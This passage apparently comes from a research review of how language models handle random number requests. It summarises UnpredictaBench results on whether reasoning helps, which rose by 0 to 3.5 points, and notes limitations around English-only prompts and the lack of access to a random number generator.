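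There is little evidence on whether reasoning helps. *UnpredictaBench* turned reasoning on for four models, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and their pass rates on the text and code tasks rose by 0 to 3.5 percentage points. One point is only four tasks, so the smallest gains could easily be due to chance. Qwen3.5-35B, which gained nothing, often listed a range of candidate values in its reasoning but kept giving the same final answer. Longer reasoning, or training models to reason about random draws, might give different results.

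All the prompts in *UnpredictaBench* are in English, as are the examples printed in the other three papers. The number a model picks most often could well differ in another language, because the training text differs. The studies also tested models without access to a random number generator. A chatbot that can run code could call one, and its output distribution would then be different and need a separate claim and test.
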